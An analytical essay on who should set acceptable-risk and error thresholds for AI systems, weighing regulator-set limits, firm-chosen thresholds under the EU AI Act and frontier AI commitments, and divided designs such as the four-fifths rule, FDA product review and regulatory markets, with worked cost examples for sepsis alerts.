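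The lack of data is a strong objection to precise limits on rare catastrophes but a weaker one to limits on many everyday systems. Tufts Medicine's evaluation of its sepsis software included more than 1,000 sepsis cases, enough to estimate the share the software missed to within about three percentage points. A regulator could base a threshold on such data, but it would still have to decide how many missed cases to accept.

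Where there is no suitable failure rate, a regulator can use human performance as the standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

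Comparison with human performance can show when a borrowed threshold is unreasonable. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. At an average speed of 25 miles an hour, that is one death per 8 million hours of driving. A limit of one braking failure per billion hours would be 125 times stricter than that, even if every failure killed someone. Such a limit could block a system that would save many lives.

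Somebody still has to turn the comparison into a test. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause fewer than five deaths per billion miles, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death. Regulators would probably have to rely on more common events, such as injuries, and on simulations of dangerous situations. They would also need to estimate how a careful and competent driver would have done, which ordinary accident statistics do not measure.

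Human performance is a poor standard when people already do badly. A loan model that discriminates no more than the staff it replaces may still discriminate unlawfully. Raman and colleagues similarly argue that an existing, uncontrolled risk does not justify accepting a comparable risk from AI.

They therefore recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds that leave a margin of safety. For example, they suggest a threshold about halfway to a human expert's ability for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw it later. The best defence of a provisional number is that companies already decide how much risk to accept whenever they release a system, as Koessler and colleagues point out. Without a public threshold, those decisions are harder to see and challenge.

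A rough threshold is easier to defend as a trigger for further action than as a limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company that exceeds a risk threshold could have to notify its regulator or carry out further tests, and that regulators should rely more heavily on such thresholds only if risk estimates improve.

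## The case for thresholds set by each firm

Even a provisional threshold from a regulator applies to every firm, including those with good reasons to choose a different one. Most current AI law instead lets each firm choose its own threshold and requires the firm to document, publish or follow it.

### Local knowledge

The best cut-off for an alert depends on what each kind of mistake costs, and the deployer usually knows this better than a regulator does. Suppose sepsis software gives each patient an accurate probability *p* of having the condition. If *B* is the benefit of alerting staff to a real case and *C* is the cost of a false alert, an alert is worthwhile on average when:

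*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Suppose *B* is 48 at two hospitals. At the first, a nurse can check a false alert in a few minutes, so *C* is 2 and the best cut-off is 4%. At the second, each false alert takes a nurse away from another very sick patient, so *C* is 12 and the best cut-off is 20%.

A national cut-off of 10% would be wrong for both hospitals. The first would send no alert for a patient with an 8% chance of sepsis, even though the expected benefit (3.84) is about twice the expected cost (1.84). The second would have to send an alert for a patient with a 15% chance, even though the expected cost (10.2) is greater than the expected benefit (7.2).

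This argument assumes that the hospital gives patients' interests as much weight as its own. If the first hospital gave only half weight to the benefit to patients, it would choose a cut-off of nearly 8% instead of 4%. A small clinic may also see too few cases to estimate *B* or *C*, and would probably do better using someone else's number.

### Slow rules and widespread mistakes

Europe's technical standards for AI show how slowly common rules can arrive. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the first harmonised standard, on how developers manage quality, came out in October 2026. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives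 4 August 2026 as the start date for the standard on accuracy. A firm can revise its own threshold in an afternoon, although this also lets it loosen the threshold quickly.

A limit on outcomes still applies when the technology changes. A rule that sepsis software may miss at most 40% of cases would apply just as well to a new model as to an old one, although it would probably become too lenient as the software improved. The argument about the speed of change is stronger against thresholds tied to a particular test, such as the 32-step cyberattack that Anterola and colleagues propose for frontier models.

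A regulator's mistake also affects every firm at once. Suppose a regulator has a 10% chance of choosing a badly wrong cut-off, and so does each of 700 hospitals. If the hospitals choose independently, about 70 will get it wrong. If the regulator chooses for all of them, there is a 90% chance that none will be wrong and a 10% chance that all 700 will be.

The expected number of badly run hospitals is 70 whether hospitals choose their own cut-offs or all use a national one, so local choice does not reduce mistakes by itself. But it lets the 70 hospitals see that the other 630 are doing better, whereas a single national cut-off leaves no results under a different cut-off to compare. Hospitals lose much of this advantage if they all copy the vendor's suggested cut-off or don't publish comparable results.

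### Liability

A firm that sets its own threshold may later have to defend it in court. Under the common law of negligence, courts consider how likely the harm was, how severe it could be, what precautions would have cost and how much they would have reduced the usefulness of the activity. The legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) describe these four factors in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* and note that courts rarely weigh them with algebraic precision.

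Suppose a hospital could pay $100,000 a year for someone to review borderline cases, and this would cut the yearly chance of a $5 million injury from 6% to 2%. The review would save an expected $200,000 a year, so a hospital that refused to pay for it would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. The hospital therefore has a financial reason to look for the right threshold even if no regulator sets one.

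Liability only works if injured people know what happened and can prove it. A patient may never learn that an infection alert failed to fire, and if the patient does sue, the hospital can argue that its doctors would have missed the infection anyway. Customers an insurer overcharges by $30 a year have little reason to sue. Liability also cannot fully deter a company that risks causing far more damage than it could pay for.

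### What the EU's AI Act requires

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must identify and estimate foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's copy of *Article 9* as amended in July 2026. The developer must then reduce these risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, add safeguards against those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information they need. The risk that remains must be "judged to be acceptable" for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

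Under the EU AI Act, the developer must test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose, but the Act does not set those thresholds. The European Commission's *Article 15* likewise requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the developer must declare in the instructions for use. The Commission is supposed to encourage common benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, but the article doesn't require it to set a minimum.

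The local-knowledge argument only partly supports this arrangement, because the deployer, not the developer, has the local knowledge. Article 9 requires developers to consider the training they can expect deployers to have and the setting where deployers will probably use the system. Those expectations are a poor substitute for a hospital's own data. A developer could partly compensate by publishing error rates at several cut-offs and letting each hospital choose its own cut-off from these.

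These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of them from August 2026. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only delayed those demands.

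Technical standards could still have set the thresholds, but the main one on risk, CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires developers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk and "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The accuracy standard is at an earlier stage. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as covering terminology, requirements and guidance for every sector, so it is unlikely to include an error rate for sepsis alerts or loan decisions.

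The Act presumes that a system complies with a requirement if it conforms to the harmonised standard for that requirement. If the risk standard is adopted in its present form, two developers could follow the same process, accept very different levels of risk and both be presumed compliant.

### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, was stricter in that it required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible" and did not mention cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino called this unworkable because a developer can always add another safeguard, and the draft gave no principled basis for deciding when to stop.

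This criticism draws partly on the history of medical devices. In 2010 the European Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider costs when deciding how far to reduce risks. The standards body then clarified that manufacturers could not consider costs in Europe. The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when manufacturers should stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost-benefit analysis in a separate document, so the strict wording may have hidden the trade-off more than it changed it.

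Fraser and Bello y Villarino would replace the strict wording with a reasonableness test that weighs a safeguard's cost and any loss of usefulness against the harm it prevents. They suggest the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) standard, under which a firm may leave out a safeguard only if it is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. Britain takes a similar approach to nuclear plants.

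Suppose three safeguards would each prevent €200,000 of expected harm, at costs of €100,000, €400,000 and €4 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test requires only the cheapest, while "as far as possible" requires all three. ALARP would probably require the first two, because a cost of twice the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate, but a cost of 20 times the benefit almost certainly would.

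The European Parliament proposed changes in this direction in 2023, and the final Act adopted some of them.

| | Commission's draft, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduce risks through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "as far as technically feasible" |
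| Outside involvement in Article 9 | None | Experts and stakeholders, when relevant | None |
| Weighing safeguards against benefits | Not mentioned | Developers weigh them against the system's benefits and goals | Only "an appropriate balance" in applying safeguards |

The adopted text is more workable than the draft, but it is still unclear about cost. A €4 million safeguard may be technically feasible but a waste of money. A developer could point out that Article 9 covers only risks that developers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or information. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* similarly proposes using ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") to help interpret acceptable residual risk. Nobody will know whether courts agree until the duties apply and somebody brings a case.

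The Act also left out much of the public involvement that Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted. They did not think firms or standards bodies had the legitimacy to decide such questions alone, and asked for guidance from regulators and input from the people affected. Their remedy therefore supports flexible thresholds more than it supports leaving the choice entirely to firms.

### Rules for frontier AI

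Rules for the most capable models also let the developer set the threshold. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models that pose "systemic risk", such as those that could help people carry out large-scale attacks. Developers that sign it commit to writing criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to develop or release a model.

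CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers choose how much risk they consider acceptable, but requires them to define measurable risk tiers in advance. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law, the AI Act, by demanding information, evaluating models and ordering developers to reduce risks.

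The commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are looser. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The UK government said the companies would take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate". No authority can penalise a company that ignores the advice or breaks its promise.

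Governments also intended to help set thresholds. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

California's SB 53 made a version of this approach compulsory in January 2026. Large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

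Companies can combine the Californian and European requirements in one document. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for this (METR, 2025). Under the template, a developer compares its risk estimates with tiers it has set itself before deciding whether to proceed.

| Rule | Who writes the threshold | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer | National authorities, which also take complaints from the public |
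| EU code of practice | Developer | European Commission |
| Seoul commitments | Developer, with government advice "as appropriate" | Nobody with legal powers |
| SB 53 | Developer | California's attorney general, if the developer fails to publish a framework or breaks it |

### The insurers' case against a model law

American insurers often deploy AI that other companies built, and they have argued for guidance instead of new legislation. In May 2025 an NAIC working group asked for views on a model AI law. Opponents pointed to the NAIC's existing model bulletin, according to Carlton Fields' *Working in Two Mediums*. S&P Global (2025) reported that 24 jurisdictions had adopted the bulletin by August.

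David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association told the working group in November that industry representatives agreed a model law was unnecessary and preferred to work with the NAIC on further guidance, according to minutes in the papers for the NAIC's December meeting, *2025 Fall National Meeting* (2025). The life insurers' trade body argued in a letter of 2 December, ACLI's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), that the bulletin and a narrower version of the NAIC's AI questionnaire would together promote "a clear and unified standard for governance".

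There is a reasonable case for letting each firm set its own thresholds. Existing law already covers insurers' use of AI, and a bulletin lets a small insurer with two simple models adopt lighter controls than a large one with hundreds. Regulators can also revise guidance without waiting for each state legislature to pass a statute.

The case for letting firms choose their own thresholds is stronger when regulators can see what they chose, but the American Council of Life Insurers wanted regulators to ask for less information. It proposed limiting first requests to a shorter count of AI systems, deleting the section on types of data, and excluding algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions. An insurer might then be able to leave out a model that recommends rejections to a human underwriter, even if the underwriter nearly always agrees. Regulators kept the section on data in later versions.

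Hilton reported that trade groups also wanted regulators to use information from the pilot only to improve the questionnaire, not to enforce the law. This was a fair request for a trial, since companies are more likely to be candid if their answers cannot lead to penalties. But making the arrangement permanent would remove much of the pressure on insurers to choose a defensible threshold.

Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who advises the NAIC on behalf of consumers, objected that putting off a model law would delay specific rights, such as the right to review and correct the information an insurer uses.

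### Whether "acceptable" means anything

If a developer alone decides what risk is acceptable, almost any risk can qualify. For example, a developer could decide that its sepsis software may miss 60% of cases, find in testing that it misses 55%, and conclude that the risk is acceptable.

A defender of the EU's approach can reply that other duties make such a choice hard to sustain. The developer has to set its threshold before the test, so it cannot choose 60% after seeing the result. It also has to declare the software's accuracy, which lets hospitals compare it with a rival product that misses 35%. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the developer's technical documentation to include signed test reports, accuracy for particular groups of people and an explanation of why its performance measures are appropriate.

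National authorities can examine this documentation, along with data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. If a system meets all the Act's requirements but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to remove the risk, according to the Commission's *Article 82*. The developer therefore makes the first judgment about acceptable risk, but an authority can overrule it.

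These duties should expose a product that is much worse than its competitors. They are less useful if every developer accepts a similar level of risk, because each product then looks normal by comparison. Fraser and Bello y Villarino make a similar criticism of the "state of the art", which in practice may mean little more than what the industry already does. An authority could still intervene, but it would have to decide for itself how many missed cases are too many.

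Insurance regulators can review a price more easily because they can compare it with the insurer's losses. An AI developer or deployer could give regulators something similar to check by stating how it weighs one kind of mistake against another. A hospital that sends alerts only above a 20% chance of sepsis treats the benefit of catching a case as four times the harm of a false alert. At a 4% threshold, the ratio is 24. An inspector could ask for the staffing figures and patient outcomes behind either ratio, and patients could object if they thought it too low. Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires developers to justify their choice of metrics, but it does not explicitly ask them to justify the level of error they accept.

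## The case for dividing the decision

A hospital that has to justify how it weighs missed cases against false alerts still chooses its own threshold, but others can examine its reasons. Supporters of a divided decision would extend this idea by having a regulator make some of the decisions in a threshold and leaving the rest to firms or independent bodies. The four decisions are what to measure, how to test it, what number to allow and what happens when a system exceeds it.

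The main argument for dividing the decision is that its parts need different kinds of knowledge. If every hospital defines a missed case of sepsis in its own way, nobody can compare the results, and no hospital gains much from a private definition. A common measure and test therefore lose little local knowledge. The threshold is harder to set centrally because it depends on staffing and on how serious each kind of mistake is. The consequence for missing the threshold probably has to come from outside the firm, since a firm that misses its own target can carry on as before.

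Existing rules and proposals divide the work in at least four ways.

### A number that starts a review

Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule, which compares the share of applicants an employer selects from each racial, ethnic or sex group. If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of "adverse impact", according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

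Suppose an employer uses AI software to screen 200 men and 100 women, and selects 120 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, a ratio of 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The employer can keep using the software if it shows that the software is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It would normally do this with a validation study, such as one showing that people with higher scores do the job better. A rejected applicant could still win a lawsuit by showing that the employer had refused an equally effective method with a smaller gap.

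The guidelines therefore set the measure, the threshold and the consequence. The employer chooses the software and its pass mark, and runs the test on its own applicants. JD Supra reports that the EEOC called the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb" and said it applied to AI selection tools. New York City's hiring law uses a similar ratio but sets no minimum.

The rule works badly in small samples. If the same employer had screened only 20 men and 20 women, selection rates of 60% and 45% would mean it selected 12 men and nine women. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 0.83 and remove the evidence of adverse impact.

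Chance alone can easily produce a gap this large. Suppose the software has a 50% chance of selecting any applicant, man or woman. With 20 applicants in each group, there would still be a 46% chance that one group's selection rate fell below four-fifths of the other's. With 200 in each group, the chance would be about 3%. If the true rates were 60% for men and 45% for women, the women's rate would fall below four-fifths of the men's 57% of the time with 20 applicants in each group. In samples that small, whether the ratio is above or below 0.8 is weak evidence of whether the software treats men and women differently.

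Researchers have known about both kinds of error for decades. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* warned that the rule would miss many cases of real discrimination and flag many fair practices as discriminatory. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, ran simulations in which the rule often indicated adverse impact even though the groups did not differ.

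The guidelines partly allow for this. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has produced an unusual pool of applicants. A ratio above 0.8 may still count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. These exceptions make the rule fairer, but an employer with a ratio of 0.82 can't be sure it is safe.

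### The four-fifths rule in 2026

The federal government is now abandoning the guidelines. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, concludes that they are unconstitutional because employers can be liable for unequal effects whatever their likely intent. Under its reading of the law, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. A low ratio would then lead to very little scrutiny, since most employers could give a rational reason for using a test.

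NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own regulations on 31 July, and that this has limited effect on private employers. The EEOC planned to finish rescinding its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the rescission to the White House for review.

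Rescission would not change Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still challenge a practice with a disparate impact, and the employer would still have to defend it. But employers would lose the official method for proving that a test is job-related, which the National Law Review describes as a safe harbor. They could face much the same liability with less idea of how to avoid it. Companies themselves might accept this argument for common triggers.

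### A number for each product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges medical software one product at a time. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software recommends a referral to an eye specialist or a retest in 12 months.

The main trial of IDx-DR had goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a system detects, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. The goals therefore allowed a false negative rate of 15% and a false positive rate of 17.5%. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the system, and colleagues reported in 2018 that it achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity in 819 patients.

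The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could have been below the 85% goal. The trial included about 200 patients with the disease, and it would have needed nearly 900 for the same result to put the whole interval above 85%. A regulator that publishes a goal of 85% therefore also has to decide whether the estimate or the whole interval must exceed it.

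The FDA did not turn these goals into a general minimum. Its classification rule for this type of software requires developers to report sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results, but sets no minimum values. Developers of similar products can usually seek clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so the first product's results can become an informal benchmark. Since 2022, the law has also let developers ask the FDA to approve planned updates in advance, along with the method for testing them.

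The FDA fixes the measures for a whole class of products but judges each product's test and number separately. It also controls the consequence, because a developer cannot sell a product that the FDA refuses to authorise. This process resembles an insurance regulator's review of a rate filing, which also has no common pass mark.

Product-level review can consider the disease and what happens after a mistake. A missed case of slowly worsening eye disease may be found at the next test, while a missed case of sepsis can kill within days. But reviewing each product takes time and expertise. It also requires a later check on performance in ordinary use, because a clinic with different cameras or patients may get worse results than the trial did.

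### Public outcomes and private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments set the outcomes and license private companies to work out how to achieve them. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while industry bodies that have the knowledge do not answer to voters. When they wrote the paper, Hadfield was at OpenAI and the University of Toronto, and Clark was at Anthropic.

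A government would start by choosing an outcome, such as how often banks approve fraudulent transactions. Private regulators would apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it. Every bank would then have to hire a licensed regulator, which would write detailed requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark expect some of these regulators to build their own AI tools, for instance to sample a bank's transactions automatically.

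If the government allowed banks' software to approve at most two frauds in every 10,000 transactions, one private regulator might test each bank's software monthly on past data, while a rival might check live transactions every hour. The government could compare the fraud rates at each regulator's client banks, so it would not need to know in advance which method was better.

In this example, the government makes the main decisions about the measure and the number. Private regulators choose the test, and both have some control over the consequence. Hadfield and Clark would also allow vaguer outcomes, such as a "reasonably low incidence of accidents" for self-driving vehicles. Private regulators would then effectively choose the number too, unless the government set one when granting licences.

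Banks may choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark want governments to make rules that protect the integrity of the market, and a government could presumably withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients had too much fraud. This should work reasonably well for fraud, since a large bank produces plenty of data every month.

Regulatory markets would work much less well for rare disasters. Suppose one private regulator oversees 20 companies that each have a 1% yearly chance of a serious accident, while a more lenient one oversees 20 companies with a 2% chance. The stricter regulator has a 37% chance of seeing no serious accidents in five years, and the lenient one has a 13% chance. The government could not reliably tell them apart by their results and would have to judge their methods, which it lacks the expertise to do. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will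 not suit every circumstance.

### Principles first, rules later

Regulators may not yet know which outcome to measure or what threshold to set. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that frontier AI regulation start mostly with principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers comply, while governments urgently built up their own expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time, and developers might eventually have to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol.

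Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and can encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. Schuett and colleagues treat rules and principles as ends of a spectrum. For each safety practice, they ask how specific the requirement should be and who should specify it. A regulator could therefore set a precise rule for reporting incidents while letting developers set the threshold for dangerous capabilities.

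At first, the developer proposes the measure, the test and the threshold. The regulator mainly decides what happens if the developer's approach seems inadequate, and can demand changes. As knowledge improves, the regulator can set more of the measures, tests and thresholds itself.

The recommendation assumes that regulators and developers understand the risks poorly, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. It also assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, but that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. Finally, it assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that they are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

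Several of these assumptions are doubtful for ordinary systems. Hospitals have years of data on sepsis alerts, and a small clinic may struggle with a vague duty to be safe, so a health regulator could start with fixed measures and tests. The assumptions are more plausible for frontier AI, though the last one needs some evidence. An official judging a safeguard against biological attacks has much less evidence to work with than one comparing an insurer's prices with its claims.

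The regulator may also never issue the rules. Colorado's waiver for reports on bias testing was temporary at first and now has no end date. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to publish a measure and a test by a set date, or to explain why it still cannot.

The four designs divide the decisions as follows.

| Design | Measure | Test | Number | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
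| Four-fifths rule | Central | Employer, on its own applicants | Central | Central: the employer must justify the practice |
| FDA review | Central, for each class of product | Developer proposes, FDA judges | FDA judges for each product | Central: no sale without authorisation |
| Regulatory markets | Central, if the outcome is a metric | Private regulators | Central, if the outcome is a metric | Private regulators and government |
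| Principles first | Developer, at first | Developer, at first | Developer, at first | Central: oversight by the regulator |

### What specialists prefer

The expert survey by Schuett and colleagues supports some ways of dividing the decision more than others. They invited 379 people in September and October 2024, mostly from an OECD network of AI policy experts, and published the results in August 2025. Of the 166 who took part, 116 finished. The scores below are averages on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

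| Proposal | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| A company that exceeds a risk threshold should examine the system further before deploying it | 1.49 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies should both set thresholds, for example with governments setting outer bounds | −0.03 |
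| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| Companies should set thresholds alone for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The respondents strongly supported further examination when a system exceeds a risk threshold, but averaged zero on whether exceeding one should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment. The main reason they did not favor strict rules was that current methods for estimating risk are unreliable. They also agreed, averaging 1.28, that accredited third parties should check whether systems exceed thresholds.

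The experts gave no overall support, with a score of −0.03, to having regulators set an outer limit and companies choose their own thresholds within it. They preferred panels, which bring more people into the decision but do not necessarily divide it, since one panel could set the measure, the test, the number and the consequence for everyone. The survey is therefore better evidence for wide participation and outside checks than for splitting up those four decisions.

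Respondents from the private sector were less supportive of some triggers. They gave an average score of 0.5 to the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. Some respondents also doubted that members of the public had enough technical knowledge to give useful advice.

Schuett and colleagues caution that they did not ask whether thresholds were appropriate, so their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable. They also defined a threshold as a point above which a system needs additional safeguards. That definition is closer to a trigger than to a limit, and may have made triggers seem the more natural choice.

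### Who answers for a divided decision

Dividing a decision can leave nobody answerable for it. Suppose a regulator fixes the definition of sepsis and the test, a developer trains the software, and a hospital chooses the cut-off. A patient dies after the software fails to raise an alert. The hospital can say the software passed the official test, the developer can blame the hospital's cut-off, and the regulator can say it didn't choose the cut-off. If the regulator had set the cut-off as well, it would have had to defend that choice.

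Supporters can reply that the law should assign each decision to a named body and specify who must act when a system exceeds the threshold. Capital rules for insurers do this well because the insurer and the regulator share the work, but each knows the level at which it must act.

Patients may not get an answer even when one body makes the whole decision. A hospital that chooses its own measure, test and threshold may never have to publish its error rates, so patients have nothing to challenge. With a common measure and test, they could at least see if their hospital misses twice as many cases as the one across town.

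This defence works best for the four-fifths rule and the FDA's reviews, where it is fairly clear who has to justify what. It is less convincing for regulatory markets, because a private regulator may hesitate to penalise a company that pays it and can switch to a rival. Under a principles-first approach, a developer could claim that the regulator had seen its threshold and raised no objection. Requiring the regulator to accept or reject each threshold in writing would make that excuse harder to use.

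### When a trigger becomes a limit

Firms may treat a trigger as a limit if the review that follows is expensive or risky. The employer in the worked example could commission a validation study, or it could avoid the review by giving three of the men's places to women, without finding out whether its software was any good. The selection rates would then be 58.5% and 48%, and the ratio would rise to 0.82, which meets the threshold.

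The Office of Legal Counsel makes this a central objection to the guidelines, which it calls a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city, holding that it lacked strong enough evidence that using the results would have made it liable. The Court had warned in 1989 that employers might adopt quotas if statistical gaps alone could support a claim.

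According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders have disputed the Justice Department's legal reasoning. They argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. They also criticise the department's opinion for relying heavily on a concurrence in the New Haven case that no other justice joined. This is a reasonable reply to the constitutional argument, but employers still have an incentive to adjust the numbers. The New Haven case shows that an employer can overreact to the threat of liability, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

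The constitutional objection also applies only to race and other protected characteristics, so it would be a serious obstacle to a federal bias trigger for AI but not to a trigger for missed cases of sepsis.

How much a review trigger comes to act as a fixed limit depends largely on how demanding the review is. Colorado's 5-point trigger, for example, led to a much stricter test. A regulator that wants a trigger only to prompt a review should therefore design one that a sound system can pass at a reasonable cost.

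Some hardening of a review trigger into a limit may be useful. If a hospital improves its software to avoid a review for missing more than 40% of cases, its patients benefit. But the hospital could also get below 40% by lowering the software's cut-off for raising an alarm, which would give nurses more false alarms to check. A trigger that covered both missed cases and false alarms would make it harder to avoid a review by trading one kind of error for the other.

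## Whether one number can be right for different uses

A trigger that covers both missed cases and false alarms is still appropriate only if the same error rates suit everyone it applies to. The right balance between the two errors depends on the consequences of each and how common the condition is.

### The best cut-off

The earlier rule for sepsis alerts works for any system with calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 20% of the people it scores at 20% turn out to be real cases. If a false positive costs C_FP and a false negative costs C_FN, the deployer should act on a probability *p* when:

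*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The best cut-off depends only on how harmful a missed case is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally harmful, the best cut-off is 50%, and if a missed case is nine times as harmful, it is 10%.

An online shop might use AI to refuse dishonest refund claims. If it loses $10 when it refuses an honest customer and $20 when it pays a dishonest one, it should refuse a claim only when the chance of dishonesty is above 33%. A clinic might use an equally accurate system to choose patients for a follow-up test. If an unnecessary test costs $1 and a missed case costs $50, the clinic should test anyone whose chance of illness is above 2%.

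Each handles 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 are positive, and can choose between two settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 5% |
| False positives | 450 | 1,800 |
| False negatives | 200 | 50 |
| Cost of the shop's errors | $8,500 | $19,000 |
| Cost of the clinic's errors | $10,450 | $4,300 |

The shop should choose A and the clinic should choose B. For either of them, the wrong setting more than doubles the cost.

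Two deployers that weigh missed cases against false alarms in the same way may also need different settings. Moving from A to B here adds 1,350 false positives and prevents 150 missed cases, so it is worthwhile only if a missed case is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. That break-even ratio depends on the base rate, which is 10% in this example. The ratio would be 44 at the 2.2% base rate for sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland, and 13 at the 7.1% rate at Oregon Health & Science University. If both hospitals considered a missed case 30 times as bad as a false alarm, Oregon should choose B and MetroHealth should choose A.

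### What a common cap does

Suppose a regulator forbids false positive rates above 10%. The shop already uses setting A, so it is unaffected. The clinic has to give up setting B, which raises the cost of its errors by $6,150. It would do better to drop the software and test all 10,000 patients, which would cost only $9,000 in unnecessary tests.

A 10% cap on false negatives has the opposite effect. The clinic can keep its current setting, but the shop has to switch to B and loses another $10,500. If the regulator imposes both caps, neither setting is lawful.

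Intermediate cut-offs reduce the damage. If the scores of positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width, the clinic could comply with a cap on false positives by accepting a rate of exactly 10%. It would then miss 11.4% of positive cases, and its errors would cost about $6,600. But no cut-off would satisfy both caps, because the lowest rate the system can achieve for both errors at once is 10.7%. The two caps together would therefore ban software that helps both the shop and the clinic.

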